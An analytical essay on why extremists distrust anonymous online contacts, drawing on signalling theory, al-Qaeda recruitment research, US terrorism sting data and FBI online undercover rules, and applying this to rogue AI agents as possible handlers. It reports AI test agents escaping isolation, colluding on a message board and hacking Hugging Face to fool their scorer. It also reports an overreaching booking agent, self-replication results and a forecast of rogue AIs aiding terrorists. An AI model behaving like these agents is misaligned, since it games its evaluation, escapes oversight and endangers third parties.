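# Extremists' distrust of anonymous online contacts, and what it means for rogue AI agents and police impersonation

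## Handlers, informants and autonomous AI agents

Some people who plan political violence look online for advice, money, materials or encouragement. Police forces and intelligence services have long replied to such people under false names, and many extremists know that an unknown contact who offers help may well be working for the state. Some AI systems can now run for days without supervision, write to people and use online services, so an offer of help with an attack could in principle also come from software that nobody controls.

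Suppose a man writes in an extremist chat group that he wants to attack a government office. A few days later he gets a private message from an account he does not recognise. The sender agrees with him, offers advice and mentions a friend who can supply materials. The sender may be a real sympathiser, a police officer, a fraudster who will take his money and vanish, or an AI system. Any of them could send the same words, so he can infer little from the message about who wrote it. The officer might also use an AI system to write the messages, which would make those two cases even harder to tell apart.

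### How a sting runs

A handler is a person or system that directs, advises or supplies someone else's plot from a distance, which is the role the unknown account is offering to take on. An informant is a civilian, often paid, who secretly reports to the police or an intelligence service, while an undercover agent is an officer who hides that identity from suspects. Either can act as the handler in a sting operation, in which police or informants pose as accomplices and offer a suspect the chance to commit a crime.

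A sting on the man in the chat group might begin when an informant in the group sees his post and tells the police, who open an investigation. The informant then writes to him, agrees with his views and over several weeks asks what he has in mind. When the man names a building, the informant introduces a friend who claims to have access to explosives but is an undercover agent. The agent meets the man, records the conversation and asks whether he is sure, and the man says he is. Police technicians build a device that cannot explode, and the agent gives it to him. He leaves it outside the building and tries to set it off, and officers arrest him.

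The prosecution builds its case mainly on the recordings and that last act. His lawyer may plead entrapment, the claim that the state induced a crime he would not otherwise have committed. Countries test that claim differently, and researchers can learn how common such cases are only from court records.

Until his arrest, the man's experience was the same as that of a plotter with a real supplier. Other extremists who read about the trial can learn that a helpful stranger may be a police officer. They have no easy way to tell which strangers are officers, so they may come to distrust the others too.

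### Chatbots, local models and rogue agents

In computing, an "agent" is a piece of software, not an undercover operative. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, an explainer for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, describes AI agents as systems that work on their own to complete tasks people give them. While a chatbot answers when someone types a question, an agent has resources such as internet access or its user's personal information, and it can keep working after the user has left. Anyone can set one up by giving a large language model some tools and instructions.

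Agents sometimes go further than their users intended. Tuquero describes a man who asked his AI assistant to book a gym class in August 2026. It booked classes several weeks beyond the permitted period and removed another person from the waiting list to move him up. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Tuquero that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions that their original instructions did not set out. That would cover the gym booking, but a narrower definition fits the question of handlers better: a rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts over long periods through online tools and is under no responsible person's control. The gym assistant falls outside this definition because its owner could switch it off.

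A local model runs on the user's own computer, so no company or other party sees the conversation. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers, used one in July 2026 to analyse an attack on its systems. It had tried commercial models first, but they refused the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff then ran an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) on the company's own machines, and no attacker data left them.

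These differences affect whom a user has to trust. Someone who uses a commercial chatbot deals with a known company that may be able to read the exchange. Someone who runs a local model has chosen the software and started the conversation. Distrust of strangers applies most directly to a rogue agent, which would arrive uninvited, as the unknown account did, and the recipient would have no way to check who, if anyone, was behind it.

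### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The attack that Hugging Face was analysing is also the best-documented case of AI agents acting far outside their instructions. On 16 July 2026 the company announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. It attributed the break-in to an autonomous agent system that had carried out many thousands of actions, but did not know which model the system used. It reported the break-in to law enforcement.

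The agents belonged to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them an internal research model, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they found a flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages, got online through it and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, linked it to the break-in the next day and disclosed it publicly on 21 July. It calls the agents' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

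OpenAI then let in outside investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

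According to Tuquero, the agents attacked Hugging Face because they concluded it would have the solution to their test. METR's investigators, who read the agents' recorded reasoning, found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers but wrongly believed the automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. In METR's account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR had the better evidence, but in both accounts the agents wanted a passing score and had no interest in advancing a political aim, whether their own or anyone else's.

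The agents also remained on OpenAI's computers, in test runs that OpenAI had started. When an earlier run of the same test set off an alert in late June, OpenAI's on-call staff considered whether to stop it and advised that this was not required. People could still shut the agents down, although they did not understand what they were looking at. The July attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on the 12th. METR does not know why so many ended at once. These agents escaped their controls for a few days, but they had no way to keep operating after their runs ended.

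In the four days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's call to the company, Hugging Face could tell that an AI system was at work but not whose it was, even with a log of more than 17,000 events and its own AI tools to analyse them. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said afterwards that people who talk about cyberattacks think of nation states and hacker groups, not of a company like OpenAI. A plotter with a few messages on a phone would have far less evidence. Even if he guessed correctly that his new contact was an AI, he would not know whether a police force, a criminal or nobody at all was running it.

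### Breaking out and staying out

Handlers may need weeks or months to develop a plot. A rogue agent acting as a handler would have to keep running for that long, pay for its computing or steal it, and survive attempts to shut it down. A breakout that lasts a few days is poor evidence that any agent can do this.

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) separately tests four abilities that make up autonomous replication: obtaining resources, extracting a model's weights (its trained parameters), copying the model onto other computers, and keeping it running there for long periods. The researchers concluded that the five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly.

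The copying step has since become much easier. In May 2026 the research group Palisade Research set agents to break into vulnerable test machines and start a working copy of a model there. The group's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. A successful copy could go on to attack the next machine. A year earlier the best rate had been about 6%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The article also notes that commercial models have no access to their own weights, so the agents copied Qwen, an open-weight model, instead. The copies left by an escaped agent would therefore be Qwen models, limited to Qwen's abilities.

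Palisade's result is strong evidence that AI agents can copy themselves but weak evidence that the copies would survive, since nobody was defending the test machines or charging for their use. *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an article on the science news site Live Science, reports that the experts it interviewed were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar hacking methods than about AI escaping human control. If they are right, an extremist who is contacted by an AI is more likely to be dealing with one run by a swindler than with one acting independently.

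Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, judged in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (late August 2026) that leading agents would probably be able to set up a covert, lasting deployment inside an AI company within six months. This personal forecast concerns agents hidden on a company's own computers, and those agents would have little reason to write to an extremist. None of these works documents a population of agents that has supported itself on the open internet for months.

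### The Rogue Replication Timeline

Alvin Ånestrand's forecast *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* describes a population of rogue AI agents, some of which seek out terrorists. It builds on *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project tried to make as accurate as possible. Ånestrand, who writes the blog Forecasting AI Futures, thought events would be more chaotic. His timeline departs from the original scenario in mid-2026, when a developer openly releases a capable model. Some people run it with too few safeguards, and others deliberately send out copies to replicate, often with cryptocurrency to get them started.

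By November 2026 the scenario has about 100,000 rogue AIs in operation. Ånestrand divides them by objective:

| Objective | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% | 70,000 |
| Cyberwarfare | 20% | 20,000 |
| Miscellaneous goals | 7% | 7,000 |
| Destructive goals | 3% | 3,000 |

Some AIs in the destructive group were told to end humanity by people acting out of curiosity or malice. Others acquired harmful tendencies by accident when they retrained themselves to get around their built-in limits. The group stays small because governments and companies hunt it hardest, but it never disappears because AIs from the other groups keep moving into it. Ånestrand defines "rogue" broadly enough to include AIs that still follow the instructions of the people who launched them, as long as nobody can actually control them. A rogue AI in his sense may therefore have a human sponsor.

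These figures are one forecaster's estimates, and the month he gave for them has just passed. The evidence from Hugging Face and Palisade does not come close to showing a population that size. But his reasoning about motives does not depend on the count. If many people can launch agents that nobody can recall, a few will probably launch destructive ones.

In Ånestrand's scenario, the destructive AIs contact terrorist groups to support them, though they are not yet sophisticated enough to help much with weapons of mass destruction. He covers this in one sentence, and no group in the summary and first half of the story, which he posted on the Alignment Forum, wonders whether the offer is a police trap. No reader raises the possibility in the comments on the LessWrong copy either. One reader thought Ånestrand had underrated how hard rogue AIs would work to build "powerbases of humans", and he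 agreed that this deserved more exploration. Both assumed that an AI trying to recruit people would find some willing. That may be a fair assumption about most people, but members of violent groups have had more reason than most to expect that a generous stranger works for the police.

The scenario's most dangerous plot does not depend on such an approach. In 2027, after criminals have put a stolen model on sale, a terrorist organisation starts work on a biological weapon with AI instances that it runs for its own purposes. Ånestrand wrote in a later discussion that terrorists might use widely available AIs instead of enlisting rogue ones "if that proves to be easier". Distrust of unknown contacts might therefore keep a group away from a rogue agent without stopping it from using AI.

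Governments would face similar uncertainty. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants had to advise the US president on how to respond. They favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent.

When a plotter doesn't know who is writing, two questions arise. The first is whether suspicion would limit cooperation with a rogue AI agent that offered real help. That depends on how deep the distrust runs in practice, how often extremists set it aside for a contact who seems useful, and whether they treat an AI as they would a human stranger. The second is whether the state could exploit the uncertainty. If extremists came to believe that rogue AI agents were looking for partners, an undercover officer could pose as one and use whatever trust a real rogue agent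 could win. Once the first such case went to trial, extremists would have reason to doubt the next AI that wrote to them.

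## Theory: why a plotter cannot easily trust a stranger online

The man in the chat group needs to know whether the account that wrote to him belongs to someone who will help him or someone who will have him arrested. He cannot observe this, so he has to infer it from what the sender says and does. Signalling theory deals with situations like this, in which a sender tries to persuade a receiver of something the receiver does not observe (Przepiorka, Gambetta and Berger, 2016, *Signals of Trustworthiness in Social Exchange*). Economists used the theory to explain hiring and education. The sociologist Diego Gambetta applied it to criminals in *Codes of the Underworld*, and Thomas Hegghammer applied it to terrorist recruitment in *The recruiter's dilemma* (2013).

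### Mimicry and costly signals

Criminals cannot advertise openly for partners, and no formal institution will certify the people they find. Gambetta argues that this makes it unusually hard for them to decide whom to trust. Police officers add to the difficulty through mimicry, which means imitating the signs of a trusted group to pass as a member. *Deceptive signalling and identity mimicry*, a workshop text from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), identifies three parties in each case: the mimic, the model being imitated, and the dupe. In a sting, the undercover agent is the mimic, real extremists are the model, and the plotter is the dupe.

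The plotter takes the sender's slogans and vocabulary as evidence that the sender belongs to the movement, and he takes membership as evidence that the sender will not betray him. The second inference may be sound if real members seldom inform on one another, but an impostor exploits the first by imitating members' language.

One defence is to look for a costly signal, a sign of sincerity that a genuine member can give more easily than an impostor. The political scientist James Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, explains the idea through Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market. Employers cannot see which applicants are productive, but productive people find studying easier. They therefore stay in education long enough that less productive people would not find it worth copying them, even for a higher wage. A qualification that required the same effort from everyone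 would not separate the two groups, however hard it was.

In interview extracts that The Society Pages (2009) reprinted from the *Boston Globe*, Gambetta said people would be most surprised by criminals' seemingly irrational behaviour, such as revealing bad things they have done or hurting themselves. These acts can persuade other criminals because they are hard for someone with different loyalties or less nerve to copy.

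Gambetta divides signs into cues (features people are born with), marks (by-products of the life they have led) and symbolic signs (dress, gestures and statements). Cues and marks are usually harder to fake. Hegghammer gives the example of a battle wound from Afghanistan, which jihadists would find more convincing than a statement praising Osama bin Laden.

A text message conveys almost no cues or marks. The reader cannot see a scar, hear an accent or notice that the sender is nervous, and must rely mostly on statements, which are the easiest signs to fake. A photograph or a voice call provides some of these cues and marks, but the reader must decide whether it is real. Some signatures do work through a limited channel. PRIO notes that the IRA used a code agreed with the police to authenticate its warning calls. But such a code has to be agreed beforehand, and a plotter has had no earlier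 dealings with a stranger.

### Al-Qaeda's recruiters in Saudi Arabia

Hegghammer studied recruitment by an organisation that needed new members and knew that any of them might be an informant. He treats it as a trust game, in which a recruiter who accepts a genuine volunteer gains a fighter, while one who accepts an infiltrator may lose the whole organisation. He describes a trustworthy recruit as willing to fight, loyal and vigilant. Recruiters cannot see these qualities and must look for signs of them, which infiltrators will try to imitate. Recruiters must therefore decide whether to trust the signs themselves, which Karen Cook, in *Trust in Society*, explains is what Michael Bacharach and Gambetta call the "secondary problem of trust". Hegghammer predicted that recruiters would solve it by looking for signs that genuine volunteers could give but that were too hard for impostors to give.

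Hegghammer tested this on al-Qaeda on the Arabian Peninsula, which operated in Saudi Arabia between 2002 and 2006. The group was much weaker than the state it was fighting, so infiltration was an acute danger. It also published an unusual amount about itself. Hegghammer read and watched all of its propaganda, including 52 magazine issues, 60 theological treatises and 18 films, as well as press and television interviews with captured members. He took most of his accounts of how people joined from biographies of dead fighters. From these sources he compiled a list of 260 names and a core sample of the 69 most active and best-known fighters.

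He found no evidence that the group recruited anyone over the internet, even though it ran websites, its members used radical forums, and its magazines printed email addresses and asked readers to contribute. When people wrote in offering to join, the leaders apologised that they could not accept and told them to form their own cells. One man, frustrated by the difficulty of finding collaborators, carried out an attack alone. Recruiters also made little use of mosques after the police tightened surveillance in late 2002. They met most recruits at gatherings in private homes and at private lectures by radical preachers, where an impostor would be outnumbered and in physical danger if caught.

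Hegghammer thinks recruiters avoided the internet because they could not verify how hard a sign had been for the sender to produce. "Talk is cheap and cyber-talk is cheaper," he writes. He rejects two other explanations, that the leaders preferred to meet in person and that they feared online tracking, because the group used the internet heavily for everything else. His argument against the tracking explanation is the weaker of the two. Publishing a magazine exposes the publisher, while recruiting by message exposes both parties and requires a continuing exchange, so a group could reasonably accept the first risk and refuse the second. The group also had good reason to keep its recruiting methods out of its magazines, so their silence about online recruitment is not conclusive evidence that it did none.

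At least 38 of the 69 core members, or 55%, had fought or trained in a jihad abroad. Hegghammer regards this experience as the most reliable sign of commitment the recruiters had. Volunteers had usually spent their savings, left jobs and families, and risked injury to go. From about 1993, they also risked arrest on their return. A false claim to have gone was also hard to sustain in conversation, because veterans shared knowledge and customs that outsiders would struggle to learn. Radical opinions were a much less reliable sign. Several preachers who had voiced extreme anti-American views in 2001 and 2002 fell silent when the violence began in 2003.

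A veteran's endorsement could stand in for a war record. *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, by the sociologist James Coleman, describes the same mechanism in a farming community. When one farmer's baler broke, a neighbour asked a second farmer to help. The second farmer had never met the first, but he trusted the neighbour, who knew them both, and the hay was in before the rain. Even with a war record or an endorsement, al-Qaeda's recruits went through a longer trial in the underground before they took part in operations. In 2003 that trial included living full-time in training camps.

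Some of the signs would mean little outside Saudi Arabia. Recruiters valued knowing jihadist poetry and being able to weep during prayer, which many Saudis would find admirable and hard to fake. Online recruitment manuals listed the qualities of a good recruit but did not explain how to recognise them. Hegghammer takes this as support for Gambetta's view that much knowledge about signs is local.

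The 55% figure shows that veterans were prominent in the group, but not why. Veterans had military skills, knew one another, and may have volunteered more often than other people. Hegghammer has no list of rejected applicants, which would be the best evidence of what recruiters were screening for, and he acknowledges that he lacks first-hand accounts by the recruiters. However, at least 14 of the core members had been in prison, which favours his explanation. The authorities already knew these men, which ought to have counted against them if secrecy were the only concern. Hegghammer infers that the group valued their reliability more.

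A lone plotter approached by a would-be handler in a chat group has the same problem but fewer ways to solve it. Al-Qaeda's recruiters could choose where to meet people, ask veterans about them, and turn them away without losing much. The plotter has only the messages to judge by, and may know nobody else who would help him.

### When a contact is worth the risk

Coleman compares trusting someone to placing a bet. The decision depends on how much the person could gain, how much he could lose and how likely each outcome is. His rule can be adapted to the plotter. Let B be the plotter's gain if the contact is genuine, C his loss if the contact is a trap, and p the probability of a trap. His expected gain is then

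(1 − p)B − pC

which is positive only when

p < B/(B + C).

The numbers in the examples below are illustrative and do not come from data on real plotters.

Suppose the contact offers materials for an attack. If the offer is a trap, the plotter will go to prison for many years, a loss he might put at 20 times the gain, so C = 20B. The threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, and he should refuse unless he is at least 95% sure that the contact is genuine. Now suppose the contact only wants to discuss politics and the plotter sees little danger in it, so C = 0.1B. The threshold is 1/1.1, or about 91%, and he should keep talking even if he thinks the contact is probably a police officer.

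A suspicious plotter should therefore stop risky dealings long before he stops talking. If he puts the chance of a trap at 40%, he would, by this rule, keep chatting but refuse the materials. An observer who saw only the chat might conclude that he trusted the stranger. The plotter may also be wrong about C. In the sting described earlier, the informant talked with the man for weeks before anyone mentioned explosives, and remarks that had seemed harmless could later serve as evidence against him.

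### How much a sign should change his mind

Conversation can change the plotter's estimate of p. Say he starts at 50%, as if he faced 100 genuine contacts and 100 impostors and could not tell them apart. He then notices a sign that 90% of genuine contacts show but only 30% of impostors do. Of the 120 people who show it, 30 are impostors, so his estimate falls to 25%.

If impostors learn to imitate the sign and 80% of them show it, then 170 people show it, 80 of them impostors, and p is 47%. The sign is now almost worthless, although genuine contacts show it as often as before. Hegghammer makes the same point about recruiters, who have to keep changing their methods because infiltrators keep adapting to them. Several weeks of friendly conversation may also be a weak sign, because a patient informant would provide it as well as a sympathiser, and an AI system could do so with very little effort.

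Neither example brings p close to the 5% that the plotter would need before accepting materials. To get there from 50%, he would need a sign about 20 times as common among genuine contacts as among impostors. A record of fighting abroad, confirmed by people who were there, might be that strong, but statements in a chat are unlikely to be. Several weaker signs could together be strong enough, but only if they were independent, and an impostor who has prepared for the role will probably have learned several together.

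### Where the impostors come from

The starting figure of 50% was arbitrary. In reality the share of impostors depends on how hard people look for them, and Fearon built a model of this. In his model a target meets someone who appears to be genuine and decides whether to investigate. Investigating has a cost d, and an undetected impostor causes a loss l. If m is the share of impostors who survive an investigation, then investigating pays once the share of impostors among apparently genuine people exceeds

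d/(l(1 − m)).

If missing an impostor is 100 times as bad for a target as investigating someone, and investigations miss half of impostors, the threshold is 2%. When impostors become more common than that, targets investigate more and some impostors give up. When they become rarer, targets investigate less and more impostors try. As long as targets investigate some people and not others, the share of impostors settles at the threshold. Fearon concludes that, under that condition, the number of impostors depends on how much the targets care about catching them and not at all on how much the impostors want to succeed. Where targets have a lot to lose and can investigate fairly accurately, there may be very few impostors.

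That would reassure extremists, but it depends on investigations working. If 99% of impostors passed an investigation, the threshold in the same example would be 100% and investigating would never be worthwhile. Checking a stranger through text alone may be closer to this case. A police officer who fails to convince someone online also loses little more than an account, while an infiltrator exposed at a private meeting might be killed. Fearon's target can only investigate or accept the person as genuine, but a plotter can also refuse to deal with strangers, which makes more sense the harder they are to check.

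The evidence on mimicry in real conflicts is mostly anecdotal, as Krakowski observes in a review of *Fight, flight, mimic* (Gambetta and Hegghammer, 2024), a collection of studies of mimicry in war. He names Hegghammer's chapter on jihadist forums as one of the more systematic. He concludes from the collection that mimicry is often marginal and that people who screen for impostors often catch them because they know the area well. In the Rwandan genocide, for example, few Tutsis seem to have escaped by passing as Hutus, which Fearon attributes largely to villages where everybody knew everybody else's name and history. Fearon adds that mimicry can only be much of an issue in cities and mass societies. Members of an anonymous chat group may know even less about one another than strangers in a city do, so the low rates of mimicry in these conflicts are a poor guide to what a plotter should expect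 online.

### Who replies

A handler can still get replies even if most extremists distrust strangers online. Suppose a handler sends the same offer to 1,000 extremists, of whom 950 are wary and reply 1% of the time, and 50 are careless and reply 20% of the time. On average, 9.5 wary extremists and 10 careless ones will reply. Only about 2% of recipients reply, but about half of the replies come from the careless, who are 5% of the recipients.

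A real handler who relied on messages to strangers would thus disproportionately attract people who are bad at judging risk, and who may also be bad at keeping secrets. An undercover agent who sent the same messages would get the same replies, so the people tried after stings are a poor sample of extremists in general. Their trials may make the whole movement look more trusting than it is.

Danger can also help a group by filtering its recruits. Kolby Hanson (2020), in *Good Times and Bad Apples*, argues from cases in Northeast India that government crackdowns strengthen rebel organisations by screening out low-quality recruits. Under a more lenient policy, Naga rebel groups gained recruits and resources but became undisciplined and fragmented. In Hanson's cases, those who join despite the risk are more committed, while in the example above, many who reply have not taken the risk seriously.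 An unknown handler would probably get replies from both kinds of people. The handler would have trouble telling them apart, for the same reasons that recipients have trouble judging the handler.

### Unknown odds, politeness and company

The decision rule makes three doubtful assumptions: that the plotter knows p, that he calculates calmly, and that he wants nothing from the contact except help with his plot.

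Coleman noted that the probability is often the quantity people know least about. A plotter can read about stings in the news, but he cannot count the genuine offers that never reached a court. He also cannot count the informants who watched and never acted, because, as Fearon points out, a successful mimic usually leaves no trace. Fearon suspects that people tend to overestimate their ability to spot impostors for this reason. A plotter who knows about the impostors he spotted but not the ones he missed could be overconfident in his judgment.

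His estimate could also be wrong in the other direction. Krueger, Evans and colleagues argue in *Heuristic Trust* (2025) that suspicious people tend to stay suspicious because they never deal with the strangers who would have proved them wrong. An extremist who ignores every unknown contact will not learn how many were genuine, and he could go on avoiding them for years after the police had stopped posing as strangers online. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi, whose work Cook summarises, found that people with low general trust are also worse at judging which partners will cooperate. He suggests that they stay in fairly closed circles and give up opportunities outside them.

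Laboratory studies suggest that people often trust strangers even when, by their own estimates, they should not. The standard experiment is the trust game. In the version Krueger and colleagues describe, a player with 100 units of money can keep them or hand them to a stranger. The experimenter quadruples whatever the player hands over, and the stranger then either shares the total, which leaves the player with 250, or keeps everything. The player stands to gain 150 or lose 100, so by the decision rule he should hand over the money if he thinks the chance of betrayal is below 60%.

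*Trust at Zero Acquaintance* (Dunning, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) reports that people in trust games trust strangers far more than their tolerance for risk and their low opinion of others would justify. It attributes this to respect more than to expected reward. *Obligation at zero acquaintance* (Dunning, Fetchenhauer and Schloesser, 2020) reports that people feel obliged to trust strangers even when they privately expect to be exploited. If this is right, a plotter might keep answering an account he suspects because breaking off would feel like an accusation.

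Krueger and colleagues doubt that trust is a general social norm, because anyone who always followed it would be easy to exploit and people do not punish those who refuse to trust. They think people who lack good information fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that others are like themselves or asking friends what they would do. Assuming that others are like himself would mislead a plotter in a group that contains informants, and he can hardly ask friends without telling more people about his plans.

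Politeness also seems to have limits. A University of Cologne research summary from February 2026 describes experiments in which participants bet either on a stranger's honesty or on a stranger's ability to pass a test. When they thought success was equally likely, they bet on honesty significantly more often. A handler who claims to have useful skills or supplies might therefore have to prove it, even to someone too polite to question his honesty. All of these experiments involve ordinary participants and modest stakes, so people who will risk some money to avoid giving offence may still be unwilling to risk prison.

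The wish to belong may matter more. Some people in extremist groups want friends as well as accomplices, and they can enjoy a stranger's company whether or not the stranger is genuine. Let A be the value of that company to the plotter. His expected gain becomes (1 − p)B − pC + A, and the threshold rises to (B + A)/(B + C). With C = 20B as before, the threshold rises from about 5% to about 14% if he values the company twice as much as the practical help (A = 2B), and to about 29% if he values it five times as much.

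Krueger and colleagues describe a man in Florida who astonished his friends by preparing to fly to Tasmania to meet a woman he knew only from text messages and photographs. This is an anecdote, and the man was risking much less than a plotter would. But some of the people who wrote to al-Qaeda's magazines in Saudi Arabia seem to have felt a similar desire, since the group's leader described them as longing to join its ranks. An informant who writes to such a person every evening can be as good company as a real sympathiser.

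## Court records: how often stings occur and what the law allows

US federal prosecutors have brought hundreds of terrorism cases since 11 September 2001, and researchers have used the case files to count how many involved informants or undercover agents.

### Two counts of US terrorism cases

Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk (2015), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases*, compiled 580 prosecutions of jihadist, left-wing and right-wing defendants. An informant or undercover agent took part in 317 of them (55%), and the researchers checked each of these for twenty signs of possible entrapment. Summarising the results in *Explaining the Emergence of Entrapment in Post‑9/11 Terrorism Investigations*, Norris (2019) wrote that about 30% of cases had numerous signs. Many defendants had never expressed support for terrorism before the operation, had sympathised without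 planning anything, or had given in to relentless pressure from an informant.

Cases involving a specific plan for an attack had significantly more signs of entrapment than the rest. Informants may have pushed harder in those cases, but a bomb plot also tends to take longer than a donation, so researchers have more conversations in which to find signs. Because the signs include allegations as well as established facts, a high count means the defence had plenty to argue but does not prove that the state invented the crime.

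*Race, Entrapment, and Manufacturing “Homegrown Terrorism”* (Aziz, 2023) covers 646 federal cases against Muslim defendants between 2001 and 2021. Aziz took cases from four existing databases, added others from news reports, government press releases and academic work, and collected the court filings for each. At least 290 of the cases, or 45%, involved a sting, compared with 55% in the earlier study. The difference may be partly because an informant can report on a plot without offering anyone the chance to commit a crime. The two databases also cover different groups and periods, though they must share many cases.

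Aziz appears to count defendants rather than operations. The 36 people who raised an entrapment defence include all four men from one plot in Newburgh, New York, and all five from another in New Jersey. So there were fewer than 290 separate stings, and one informant could account for several cases.

The stings lasted ten months on average, and at least 103 lasted a year or more. In about 185 of them, everyone involved except the target was a government operative. In about 106 others, the government infiltrated an existing plot or pursued someone with real links to a foreign terrorist organisation.

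An earlier count by the journalist Trevor Aaronson was lower. He found that 49 of 158 sting defendants, or 31%, had joined plots instigated by a provocateur under FBI control, according to BuzzFeed News' *How The FBI Invents Terror Plots To Catch Wannabe Jihadis*. The two counts measure different things, since a man can propose an attack himself and still have no accomplices except informants and officers.

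### Why the share of stings is not the chance of a trap

Although about half of terrorism cases involved an informant, far fewer than half of the strangers who write to a plotter may work for the police. Suppose strangers approach extremists 10,000 times, and informants and officers make 200 of those approaches. Twenty of the 200 lead to prosecutions, and other police work leads to another 20. Half of the prosecutions then involve a sting, although informants and officers made only 2% of the approaches.

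Now suppose the state made 5,000 of the 10,000 approaches and still prosecuted only 20 people as a result. The share of prosecutions that came from stings would be the same, but half of the strangers would be impostors. Researchers can count the prosecutions but not the approaches, so they cannot calculate the probability of a trap, which the plotter's decision rule requires.

Aziz acknowledges part of this problem. The government does not disclose terrorism investigations that end without charges, so outsiders cannot tell how many stings ended that way. A man who ignored an informant's first message, or who chatted for a month and then stopped, would not be in either database. If distrust had put off nine out of ten people the FBI approached, the prosecutions could look just as they do now.

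The prosecutions do show that distrust is far from universal. *Homegrown* (Hughes, Vitro and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US research centre NCITE, counts 272 people whom federal prosecutors charged with crimes related to the Islamic State from 2014, when the jihadist group declared a caliphate, to 2025. That is about 23 a year. If stings accounted for 45% of them, as in Aziz's data, about 120 people, or ten a year, trusted an impostor enough to face charges. This estimate is rough because Aziz's cases include supporters of other groups and stop in 2021, and the share may have changed since.

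Ten people a year is not many. Norris cites research estimating that terrorist sympathisers outnumber terrorists by thousands to one, and most sympathisers will never try to join a plot, whomever they trust. Although newspapers have reported on stings for more than twenty years, the FBI still finds people who will deal with its operatives.

Some of these people never plant a fake bomb. Hughes and colleagues report that about 73% of the Islamic State cases ended under the law against material support for terrorism, which covers money, equipment and other help to a banned organisation. A suspect can break this law by giving something to an undercover agent he thinks belongs to the group.

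### The FBI's online undercover programme

The number of impostors an extremist meets online depends partly on whom the police are allowed to talk to. The Intercept's *Undercover FBI Agents Swarm the Internet Seeking Contact With Terrorists* (2017) describes the FBI's rules, drawing mainly on a secret manual dated April 2015. Since 2008 the bureau had coordinated its undercover work online through Net Talon, a programme in which employees, linguists and informants posed as ordinary internet users.

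Under the manual, FBI employees could visit a forum only if it was relevant to an investigation. They could not chat with someone to gather intelligence on that person unless the person was already under investigation. But they could post and talk to anyone, without limit, to make a false identity more credible. If they met someone suspicious this way, the FBI could open a new investigation. Informants had more freedom and could have unlimited contact with a target during an "assessment", a preliminary inquiry that the FBI could open on a loose tip.

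The FBI told The Intercept that its staff follow the same rules online as elsewhere. A spokesperson said that a site must already be connected to an investigation, and that an employee could not go into a forum "trying to bait you into conversation". Michael German, a former FBI agent at the Brennan Center for Justice, thought that letting agents talk without limit to build credibility still gave them "a pretty long rope". The manual also listed the number of posts, hours online and personas created as measures of staff performance, which gave employees a reason to increase all three.

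If staff used this freedom, some of the state's accounts on a forum would have talked mostly to people of no interest to the FBI. Those conversations would have produced no arrests, but they would have raised the share of a forum member's contacts who were impostors.

Investigators also had trouble recognising these accounts. The manual mentioned resources wasted on investigating the FBI's own online identities. One official described opening a case on an extreme forum user who turned out to be a local police department or a friendly foreign service. The article gives no count of such mistakes, but they show that some impostors could fool professionals who had far better means of checking than forum members have.

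Khurrum Wahid, a defence lawyer who has worked on many national security cases, told The Intercept that inexperienced young people become "almost smitten" with contacts who seem knowledgeable, and that these contacts often turn out to be informants or undercover agents. Wahid would meet people who fell for such contacts more often than people who ignored them. The manual is also more than a decade old, and the FBI may have changed its rules since then.

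### Two cases from 2025

The FBI was still using false identities in 2025. In February of that year, Ammaad Akhtar, a Californian in his thirties, began exchanging messages with someone he believed was a member of the Islamic State. He was writing to a "Controlled Persona", an identity that FBI agents create and maintain for investigations. The Jerusalem Post's *Man who plotted attack on alleged IDF soldier pleads guilty* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint against him.

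Over the following months Akhtar sent the persona pictures of his three guns. He wrote that he had followed a man he had seen near a synagogue and believed to be an Israeli soldier, and asked how he might "handle" him. The FBI later found that the man did not appear to be a soldier. In May Akhtar asked for help making explosives for an attack on a crowded event. On 23 June he met an undercover agent and gave him $400, two loaded guns and ammunition. The FBI detained Akhtar the next day. He pleaded guilty on 30 October 2026 to attempting to provide material support to a terrorist organisation.

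Akhtar told the persona in March 2025 that "a lot of Muslims in America are too scared to talk about jihad". The one person he found who would discuss violence worked for the FBI. Others around him may have feared informants, or they may have disagreed with him.

A second case relied much more on meetings in person. On 12 December 2025 the FBI arrested four alleged members of the Turtle Island Liberation Front, a small anti-government and pro-Palestinian group, in the Mojave Desert. Prosecutors say they went there to build and test bombs for attacks on New Year's Eve. The Intercept's *Longtime Paid FBI Informant Was Instrumental in Terror Case* (2025) describes how the FBI infiltrated the group, based on an FBI affidavit. One of the four, Audrey Carroll, gave a paid informant a handwritten plan on 26 November. An undercover agent came to a meeting on 7 December, and five days later the agent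 and the informant drove the group into the desert in two cars.

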